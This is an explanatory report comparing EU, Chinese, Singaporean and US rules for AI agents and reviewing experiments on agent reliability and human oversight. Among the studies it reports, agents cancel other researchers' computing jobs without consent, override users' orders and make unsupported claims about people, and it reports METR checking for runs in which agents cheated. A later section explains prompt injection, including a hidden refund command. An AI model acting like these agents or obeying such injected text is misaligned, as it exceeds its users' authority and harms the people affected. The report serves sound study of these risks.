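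The high-risk duties start later than lawmakers first planned. The guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, six months before the first high-risk rules were to take effect. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that a postponement passed quickly, partly because the Commission was late, and that more than 110 European businesses lobbied for a two-year pause. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until the December 2027 date, a provider can sell a recruitment agent in the EU without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements.

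### China's Implementation Opinions

China's government, by contrast, has addressed agents by name. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued their Implementation Opinions on agents, which define an agent as an intelligent system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and carry out tasks on its own. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation.

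That definition is stricter than the textbook ones, which can include a thermostat, because it requires memory. It is also vague, since the Opinions do not specify how much memory an agent needs or whether a system with four of the five abilities counts. A court would struggle to apply it, but the vagueness matters little while no penalty depends on the definition.

In their more original part, the Opinions call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that an agent may make with the user's authorisation and decisions that an agent may make by itself. Users keep the right to know what an agent decides by itself and have the final say over it, and an agent must not go beyond what the user authorised. The Chinese lawyer Meng, in the commentary *Innovation & Regulation as Inseparable Objectives*, regards this as a landmark because earlier Chinese rules on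 generative AI mostly assumed that the model would suggest and a human would act.

Sorting decisions is more precise than sorting whole systems. The same agent could track a parcel freely, ask before paying a refund and have no power to close a customer's account. However, the Opinions do not assign specific decisions to the groups. Geopolitechs lists the practical questions this leaves open, such as whether an agent may make payments, delete files or submit government forms.

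It is also unclear who "the user" is when a business runs the agent. Giving the user the final say makes sense for a personal assistant on someone's phone. But if a customer complaining about a late parcel had the final say over refunds, they could approve their own, which the shop could not afford for long.

Under the Opinions, how strictly an agent is regulated depends on where it is used. In sensitive sectors, officials will decide which uses to allow and may require companies to register agents, test them and recall faulty ones. The Opinions also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. For entertainment and office work, they rely mainly on companies' own assessments, reporting and the rules of online platforms. China's approach is closer to the EU's than its separate definition of agents suggests, since under both a medical agent would face more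 scrutiny than one that books restaurants.

The Opinions bind companies only weakly, if at all. The translated text has no start date and no penalties, and many of its sentences are instructions for officials to study, explore or improve something. Xinhua, China's state news agency, calls them guidelines in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Much of the document promotes agents, listing 19 suggested areas of use, from farming to the courts.

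China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a summary of Chinese commentary, reports that the lawyer Wang Xinrui treats the Opinions as a supporting document to a national plan of August 2025. The plan aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027. Wang reads the Opinions as addressed to governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and large platforms, and expects later legislation to settle the common legal questions. Such organisations may well follow a ministry's guidance without waiting for a penalty.

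Meng goes further and says the Opinions give companies clear boundaries and a basis for enforcement, but the text alone does not support this. Any enforcement would have to come through the binding laws Meng also lists, including the Personal Information Protection Law and the measures on generative AI. These already apply to agents that handle personal data or generate content.

New Chinese rules did take effect in July 2026, which may explain claims that the Opinions became enforceable then. Those rules, in force from 15 July, cover AI services that imitate human companions (IAPP, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, a national standards committee issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy agents (Digital Policy Alert, *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*). The law firm Morrison Foerster classes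 documents in that series as practical guidance, not binding regulation.

### Singapore's risk factors

Singapore's framework, now in version 1.5, imposes no legal duties, but it sets out how a company should compare two agents in the same line of business. The EU and Chinese texts mostly don't cover this. IMDA treats risk as a combination of how bad an error would be and how likely it is.

The severity of an agent's error depends partly on the field, whether the agent handles sensitive data, and its action-space, including whether it can change records or only read them. It also depends on whether the action can be reversed. An agent can move a meeting it booked on the wrong day, but it cannot take back an email sent to an outside party. IMDA warns that an action may be hard to reverse if it creates further obligations, as a sale or a contract does.

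Likelihood rises with autonomy, because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable than one that follows a set procedure. It also rises with the complexity of the task, the number of interacting agents, and access to the open web, where a page can contain hidden instructions that hijack the agent. It is also higher when an outside supplier runs the agent and the company cannot see how it works.

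The framework's most detailed example of these factors in use comes from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software for automating office work. Dayos replaced its own IT help desk system with an agent in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. Before the launch, it scored every type of request on how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

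| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution and carries it out once the employee who asked confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the accounts structure | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
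| 3 | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions, launching software | Nothing; engineers do the work |

Dayos gives one agent three levels of autonomy, so no single label could describe the whole system. Dayos also reserves engineers' time for the actions where a mistake would be hardest to repair. If engineers had to approve every password reset, they would soon do so without checking.

Dayos counts the password resets and access requests in its first tier as fully reversible, but their effects can be permanent. An administrator can reset a password again, but this does not undo the harm if the first request came from an impostor who has already read files. The confirmation step would not stop the impostor, because the person who makes the request also confirms it, and an audit two weeks later would find the break-in long after the damage. The safeguards also depend heavily on how actions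 are sorted, since an access request in the first tier can have much the same effect as a change of permissions in the third. IMDA reports the time and money saved but no error rate for any tier, so the case shows that the method is workable but not that it prevents harm.

Singapore and the EU also treat human approval differently. In the EU draft, a CV-ranking agent remains in the high-risk class even if a recruiter approves its output. In Singapore's framework, human approval lowers an agent's autonomy, which lowers the estimated risk. The EU's position is more cautious if reviewers tend to approve things without much scrutiny, but Singapore's gives companies a stronger reason to add approval points.

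### The United States

Congress has passed no general AI statute comparable to the EU's. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary technical standards, does most of the federal work on agents. In February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, covering industry standards, shared protocols and research into agents' security and identity. Standard ways to identify agents could help a bank tell whose software sent a payment request, but they would not determine which agents need a human's approval.

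The federal law of 2000 on electronic signatures defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to records without a person's review at the time. New York's invoice program and the shop's refund agent would fit this definition equally well, because it depends on the absence of review and doesn't require the program to plan or choose its own steps.

### Neutral rules or rules for agents

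Nannini and colleagues defend the EU's decision not to name agents. In their account, lawmakers deliberately regulated AI systems rather than particular ways of building them, so that the Act would not need a new definition whenever engineers changed the design. Most business agents share the same design, but they differ for legal purposes in the field where they operate, the outside actions they perform and whose rights those actions affect.

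On this view, a provider's basic task is to list all the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Data protection law applies when the shop's agent reads an order, and the transparency rules apply when it writes to a customer. Nobody has to decide whether the system has enough autonomy to count as an agent, so the approach works despite researchers' disagreements about agency. But it is complex. Nannini and colleagues map the AI Act together with eight other EU laws, and they wrote in April 2026 that the Commission had published no guidance specifically on agents beyond its preliminary answer.

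The inventory also works better for agents with a few defined tools than for computer-use agents. A developer cannot predict which steps the refund agent will take, but can list its three or four tools and what each one does. For a computer-use agent, the developer could list little more than "anything", and the provider would not learn which laws apply until the agent had acted.

Nannini and colleagues also concede that an agent's behaviour can drift as it accumulates memory and feedback, until nobody can tell whether it is still the system that the provider assessed. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. A supporter of neutral rules can regard this as the law working properly, because a recruitment agent whose conduct nobody can trace should arguably stay off the market.

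Gardhouse and colleagues regard drift as part of a deeper mismatch between the Act and agents. They argue that the Act tacitly relies on a system having clear boundaries when it goes on sale, its risks staying fairly stable and each company having a distinct role. Agents make all of these conditions harder to meet. The model's provider cannot foresee every risk that arises once another company adds tools, while the deployer knows the setting but not the model.

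They also criticise the Act's accuracy requirement, which presupposes a right answer. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance while balancing efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so that no single allocation is plainly correct. Enforcement is also difficult because national authorities and the Commission's AI Office share responsibility for it, and neither can easily find technical experts.

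Several of these complaints are sound but have little to do with agents. A narrow program that scores housing applicants also has no single right answer, and a shortage of experts would weaken a law on agents as much as it weakens the present one. The high-risk rules have not begun to apply, so there is no record of failed enforcement yet. The complaint that does concern agents is that high-risk classification depends on the intended purpose, which a provider fixes before sale, whereas a general agent may take on a new use whenever someone gives it a new task. The draft guidelines reduce that problem by treating broadly marketed systems as high-risk, but classification is still based on the listed uses rather than on a system's power to act.

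Chinese law offers a clearer example of a neutral rule that is hard to apply to agents. Meng explains that under the Personal Information Protection Law, a product may collect only the data it needs, for purposes it has announced. An ordinary app can list those data in its privacy policy. An agent with general permission to use someone's computer may open documents and passwords that the user never mentioned, and it is hard to predict which of them a task will require. The principle of collecting only necessary data still makes sense, but companies need specific guidance on how to apply it, such as asking for consent folder by folder.

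A separate legal category for agents would not automatically supply that guidance, and it would revive the problem of definitions. If the duties depended on a loop, a company could avoid them by replacing the loop with a long fixed script that moved the same money. New York's invoice program would again fall outside the rules. Specific rules are much easier to justify when they concern actions, as in China's proposed sorting of decisions and Singapore's attention to what people can undo.

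The EU could borrow that idea without defining agents, by adding duties for any AI system that can make large or irreversible changes without a person's approval. Such a rule would cover the invoice program and the refund agent, but not an agent that can only read the order database. It would also need thresholds, because otherwise a small shop refunding £12 for a lost parcel would face the same paperwork as a bank moving millions, and companies would have to reassess simple automated payments that have run without trouble for years.

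## Controlled tests of what agents do when left to work alone

Whether approval for large or irreversible actions is worth the delay depends on how often an agent goes wrong without it. Researchers can study this by giving an agent a task, leaving it alone and checking what it did. Some tests measure capability, meaning whether the agent finishes the task, and others measure its conduct along the way. The shop's refund agent could do well on capability and badly on conduct by closing every complaint with refunds that the shop's policy forbids.

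### How long a task an agent can finish

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the best-known measure of capability, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. It describes how hard a task an agent can manage, but the name misleads people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent can run alone for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

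METR first pays professionals to do the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. METR then runs the agent on each task six times and checks for runs in which it cheated. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success, *p*, to the length of the task, *t*. In its usual form the curve is

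p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The same curve gives horizons for stricter standards. If *b* is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% has a three-hour horizon at 80% and a horizon of about seven minutes at 99%. METR publishes the 80% figure but not the 99% one, which would require many more very short tasks and would depend heavily on a few faulty ones. A shop that can tolerate one bad refund in a hundred therefore can't find its answer on METR's chart.

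The published figures have risen quickly. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take that number literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks.

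*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

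### Objections to the time horizon

Thin data was already a weakness of the older tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and that it had measured human times for only five of those. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, tests how much uncertainty in the human times affects the results. The trend was much less sensitive to it than the individual horizons were. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anything from about 5 to 28 hours.

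Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

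*How to game the METR plot*, a post written when the suite was smaller, makes the more basic objection that AI companies train their models on exactly the sort of cybersecurity and machine learning problems METR sets. With only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that the post treats as decisive, one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. METR itself describes its tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work. They have clear instructions and answers that software can check, and they suit a new hire who knows nothing about the project.

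Agents do worse on work without a checkable answer. In one of METR's new tasks, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, however, and Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. At the research group Epoch AI, Hong tried six models on the group's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

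OpenAI's account of its own researchers' agents is similarly mixed. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, a second post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), gave more detailed results. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on models in training but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. An average across these tasks would be of little use to a manager judging how well agents do any one of them.

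*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such company data to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Naam estimates that the 80% success horizon for real work is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. The extrapolated figures are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The gap is too large to dismiss, but part of it may come from requiring a success rate as high as 80%. Naam acknowledges the criticism that some of the companies' tasks were impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible as set, no agent could reach 80% at any length.

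The parcel agent's job is short and mostly well defined, so METR's tests are probably a better guide to how well it does that job than to how well agents do research. They are a poorer guide to whether it can tell an honest complaint from a false one, because no program can score that answer.

### Consistency

A 50% success rate can mean that an agent completes the same half of the tasks every time, or that it has an even chance of completing each one. METR found a mixture of the two when it examined how OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had varying results on the rest.

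The consistent failures are easier to manage because a trial run exposes them and the business can give that work to a person. On the variable tasks, even six successes in a row are weak evidence of near-perfect reliability, since an agent that fails one time in ten has a 53% chance of passing all six runs.

An agent can do some parts of a job well and others badly. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic asked Claude to run an office shop at a profit, choosing the stock and setting the prices. Claude spotted a demand for speciality drinks and found suppliers, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. At one point it offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. By the end of the month it had lost money.

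A later version with better models, and a second agent as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. But the same system lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Success in the first office was a poor predictor of results in the second, partly because the journalists were different customers. If a chatbot had recommended the same prices to a human shopkeeper, the shopkeeper could have objected before any money was lost.

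Gardhouse and colleagues extend their criticism of the EU AI Act's accuracy requirement to its other two measures, consistency and robustness. Consistency is not enough, because an agent that sold the cubes below cost every day would be perfectly consistent. Robustness, which concerns how well a system copes with errors and unfamiliar conditions, is closer to what went wrong at the newspaper.

### A hundred steps, with and without repairs

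Long tasks give small errors many chances to spoil the result. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent of one another, the agent never repairs one, and a single error ruins the task. The chance that a 100-step task succeeds is then

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. The chance falls to one half after 69 steps. To finish 100 steps successfully nine times in ten, the agent would need an error rate of about one step in a thousand. An error rate that seems excellent for a single answer can therefore be poor for a long run.

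Real agents often do better than this because they can notice mistakes. A coding agent runs its program, gets an error message and changes the faulty line. If it repairs half of its errors, the uncorrected error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises to 61%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance is 90%. For long tasks, better checking can matter as much as making fewer mistakes.

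Time horizons of several hours would be hard to explain if agents didn't correct their own mistakes. If any uncorrected error makes the task fail, an agent that completes a 300-step task half the time can leave errors uncorrected in only about 0.23% of its steps. METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each fix exposes another fault, so the work is largely finding and fixing errors.

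The independence assumption also fails in practice, which can make results worse or better. One false stock figure may corrupt every later order, while an agent that misunderstands one kind of task may fail at it every time but do well on others. The 37% figure shows how errors accumulate and should not be used to forecast how any particular product will perform.

Repairing an error also requires a chance to try again. An agent can rewrite a line of code, but it may be unable to recover a refund sent to a stranger's account. Errors can accumulate in the same way when a person follows a chatbot's instructions through 100 steps, but the person sees each result and can stop when one looks wrong. With an agent, the agent itself or the software around it has to check the results, unless the deployer adds points where a person must approve the agent's work.

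### Reaching a goal by means nobody authorised

A finished task doesn't show how the agent did it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulates a workplace in which between 4 and 16 researchers each give an agent a queue of computing jobs to finish overnight. The jobs share one budget of tokens, the units of text that models process, and the budget never covers all of them. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million.

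Each agent starts out knowing only its own user's priorities. It can message the other agents, and it has a tool that can start jobs, cancel them or change how much computing they get, including other researchers' jobs. Nobody tells the agents to attack one another's work. On average, agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and on the Chinese model Qwen shut down other researchers' jobs without agreement or notice between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 never did.

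Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. The score counted the value of all work finished by morning, so stopping a colleague's minor job could free tokens for something more important, though the colleague would still be unpleasantly surprised. A company that judged its agents only by total output might end up choosing the ones that interfered most.

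The takeovers also show the difference between having access to a tool and having permission to use it in a particular way. The software allowed any agent to stop any job, but the owners of the stopped jobs had not agreed. A simple technical control could restrict each agent to its own user's jobs, though it would also prevent useful reallocations that everyone had agreed to. The count of takeovers depends on Claude Sonnet 5's judgments of whether the owners' agents had agreed, which Paliskara and colleagues did not check against human judgments.

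In a second setting, agents arrange a shared meal or booking for a group. One user asks for something specific, such as only a side dish, but the others' agents can edit the same order and might add a dish the user had declined. With each of the four models tested, agents made at least one edit that went against the user's request in 65% to 77% of runs. Agents running on the two Claude models also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of their runs.

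A chatbot could make the same false claims, and it could advise a researcher to cancel a colleague's computing job. But the researcher would have to find the job and type the command, and might decide that doing so was wrong. Someone who pasted in every suggested command unread would lose that safeguard. An agent can cancel the job without a careless or ruthless user, because it can act while its user is asleep and unaware that the job exists.

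Paliskara and colleagues created a conflict in every run, so their rates show how often an agent behaves badly once a conflict arises, not how often agents interfere with other people's work in offices. The rate in offices also depends on how often such conflicts arise. If one arose in one run in a thousand and the agent then behaved badly half the time, the rate would be one in two thousand. It could be far higher on a crowded computing cluster. Only records of real use can show how often these conflicts arise, and agents may respond to them differently when the people, tools and stakes are real.

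### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Some unauthorised actions begin with an outsider. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. A customer might write to the shop about a late parcel and add, in white text on a white background, a command to refund every order from the same address. The clerk would see only the complaint, but the agent's model would also process the command.

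The attack works because the shop's instructions and the customer's message reach the model as text in the same prompt. Developers can mark which part came from the shop and train the model to give it priority, but the model still has to interpret outside material to do its job. It cannot ignore every instruction in an email, because some are legitimate, such as "please send the replacement to my office."

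The success rate for a single attempt at one of these attacks understates the danger from a persistent attacker, who can try repeatedly. If a hidden instruction works only 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails containing it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, because the agent has to resist all 100. Tests that allow unlimited attempts may overstate the danger from a casual attacker.

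The damage from an attack, like the damage from a mistake, depends on the agent's tools and permissions. An agent that can read customers' records and send emails could leak addresses. The shop's £50 threshold, if the payment system enforces it, would stop a £500 refund but not ten refunds of £50. Using a second model to check outside text for attacks can help, but that model may also be deceived.

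Chatbots are also vulnerable to hidden instructions. The same email could make the shop's drafting tool promise a refund in a letter, which a clerk in a hurry might send. A hidden instruction could also distort a summary that someone uses to make a decision. In both cases a person has to act on the output before it causes harm, whereas an agent that can send emails could leak information without anyone's help.

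Agents can be tricked without a hidden message. The employees persuaded the agent running Anthropic's shop to give them discounts just by asking. They were customers the agent was supposed to serve, which made it harder for the agent to treat their requests as an attack.

### Teams that work for one client

When a business divides a large job among several agents, the team can behave worse than the same model does alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single coding agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that is fatal in this scenario if missed.

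Under the instructions, the program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 have sepsis, so the program must treat at least 27 of them to meet the safety target. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost is then $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore can't meet both targets, and the researchers recorded which one they sacrificed.

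Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which means they missed about 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

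Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who fail to help because others are present. Each coder worked on its own part. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to attempt a fix once they knew. Across the models, the single agent's average advantage was 24 points. It shrank to 4 points after the analysis accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, so these three behaviours explain 84% of the advantage.

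That result supports the earlier point about repairs, since the safer runs were largely those in which an agent checked the finished program and tried to correct it. It is still a statistical association, because the researchers did not randomly assign which runs would include testing. The explanation also fits the recommender less well, because the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap there with only one model, Opus 4.7.

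Several remedies did not work reliably. Srinivasan and colleagues had agents review one another's code, sometimes with instructions to look for safety problems across the whole system. They also tried a group chat and, in another version, told every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. On the sepsis task, the chat helped two of the models somewhat, but neither the reviews nor telling each coder it was responsible closed the gap.

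Teams did best when one coder was named safety lead, with authority to change any file, and the project manager wrote a safety specification before dividing the work. With both changes, they returned to the single agent's range on the sepsis task with every model. On the recommender task they came within a few points, except for the Opus 4.6 teams, which remained 8 points behind. The specification seems to work differently from the safety lead. It hardly changed how often agents tested the program, and probably made the individual coders more cautious.

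The study's findings are limited because the researchers tested only Anthropic models, always set two conflicting targets, and took the single agent's choice as the standard of good behaviour. A team given achievable targets might show no gap. The same harm could also occur without agents if a hospital's engineers asked a chatbot for eight pieces of code and joined them without testing the result. Their program could miss just as many patients. An agent team makes this easier by removing the engineers, who might have run the program once before using it.

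### Agents that work for different people

Agents working for different users have a harder problem because nobody has given them a common goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues compared a single coordinator serving all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In the computing scenarios, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result with Opus 5, and the teams achieved 30%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Larger teams also had more idle agents. In Sonnet 5 teams, the share that did anything fell from 66% with four agents to 10% with sixteen.

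Adding an agent to direct the others improved the results at every team size. When this agent was instructed to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. Like Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead, the directing agent takes charge of something the others neglect. But this remedy depends on someone being able to appoint a leader, which is easier inside one laboratory than among strangers' agents that use the same booking site.

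A third setting was a fully booked clinic. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move a routine patient's appointment to another slot. When the urgent patients' details arrived over several calls, teams of Opus 5 agents managed this for 70% of patients and the coordinator for 85%. The teams often failed to act on information they had. In 80% of the cases they missed, some agent had all the facts showing that the patient was urgent by the end of the run. Being able to send messages did not necessarily help, since Opus 5 teams that could not do so did better than those that could.

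Clear instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. The teams were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call. The coordinator scored 84.3% without these instructions, so the comparison favors the teams. A human receptionist with a chatbot would work much like the coordinator, taking all the calls and keeping one calendar. The receptionist could also overlook an urgent patient, but not because 50 separate assistants were each waiting for another to act.

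In the shared meals and bookings, the main fault was timing. Agents almost always sent their users' requests to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often paid before the message reached it. Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5's failed cases with a control that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, and the request was then respected in 73% of them. Rerunning them without the control fixed 45.5%, so much of the improvement could be due to chance. Written house rules also helped, but agents still overrode one another.

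Agents can fail as a group even without tools. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari tested agents in a game with two roads and gave them all the same forecast about the other players. The agents crowded onto the same road, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by being the only one to switch. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. Chatbots could cause the same jam if enough drivers asked the same model for a route and followed its advice.

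## Experiments on whether people can supervise automated systems

In most of those tests, nobody checked the agents' actions before they took effect. The usual remedy is to put a person in charge, and the EU's AI Act requires this for high-risk systems. Whether it works depends on how often that person notices something wrong. Researchers can measure this by planting errors and counting how many people catch them.

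### What the law asks of a supervisor

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the Act's rule on human oversight, as amended to July 2026. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, supervisors must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The provider must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. The level of oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

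Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action or set a minimum number of errors a supervisor must catch. A company could provide a trained clerk, a clear screen and a stop button without finding out whether the clerk notices mistakes. The word "effectively" might support a stricter reading. Nannini and colleagues argue that the European technical standard on oversight will have to deal with systems that take many steps by themselves. The standard was still a confidential working draft when they wrote in April 2026.

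Some of these powers are also harder to use with an agent. A recruiter can ignore a ranking of CVs before anyone receives a rejection, but the online shop may be unable to reverse a refund once the customer has spent it. If a clerk stops the shop's agent after it pays a refund but before it updates the order, the next run may pay the customer again. Stopping the agent safely therefore requires a procedure for finishing or undoing the current step.

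### Approving, checking in and watching

If the clerk must approve each action, the agent waits for her before every lookup, refund and email. If she approves only at chosen points, it might stop once to show her its plan and again before any refund above £50. If she only watches, the agent carries on unless she stops it.

Supervisors see different things depending on when an agent consults them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong detail that the agent enters later, such as another customer's order number. If an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the supervisor learns of the action but cannot stop it.

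A person supervising an agent by watching it has to follow its actions as they happen. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), many participants missed quick actions, such as adding an item to a shopping cart, and could not accurately recall what the agent had done. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested whether supervision protects people from manipulative website designs. Supervision helped, largely because participants ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, but focusing on the agent made them less aware of the manipulation.

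### The older evidence from narrow systems

Research on automation bias began decades before today's agents. For example, a loan officer who uses a program to score applications may approve a bad loan because the program scored it highly, or overlook signs of fraud because the program raised no alarm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related effect called anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own.

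Reliable systems can make supervision worse. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": as a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice in the skills needed when it fails. Later research found that people monitor reliable automation less closely, especially when they have other things to do.

Adding a person does not necessarily improve decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A bank should not assume that having a person check its automated loan decisions is worthwhile, though an average over so many tasks cannot show whether it is.

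### Approving a plan

Supervising an agent can mean judging a whole sequence of actions instead of a single score. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 online participants an agent that planned everyday tasks and then carried them out in a simulation. The six tasks included exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

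Editing helped a little when the plan had an obvious fault. The currency plan put two trades into one step, so the agent missed one of them. None of the participants who had to accept this plan got the right result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. But participants also damaged good plans. In the alarm task, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% when participants could edit a correct plan and the agent then carried it out alone.

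Correcting individual steps helped most with the trip to Japan, where success rose from 6% to 23%. The plan for that task was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Across all six tasks, the four groups' success rates ranged from 47% to 56%, and involving people did not consistently improve results.

Participants were also poor at recognising a bad plan. No more than a tenth of any group judged correctly whether to trust the flawed plan for booking a television repair. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, so current agents should produce fewer bad plans. Better plans may not make supervision easier, because a person who edits mostly good plans has more chances to spoil one.

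Checking an agent's work before it finishes can save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. Participants finished 13.54% faster when the agent stopped for confirmation at intermediate points than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. An early error is easier to fix before other steps depend on it. However, Zhou and colleagues chose the confirmation points to minimise time rather than harm.

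### Checking finished work

Another approach is to let the agent finish and then check its trace, the record of its steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and guessed it, and only three participants noticed.

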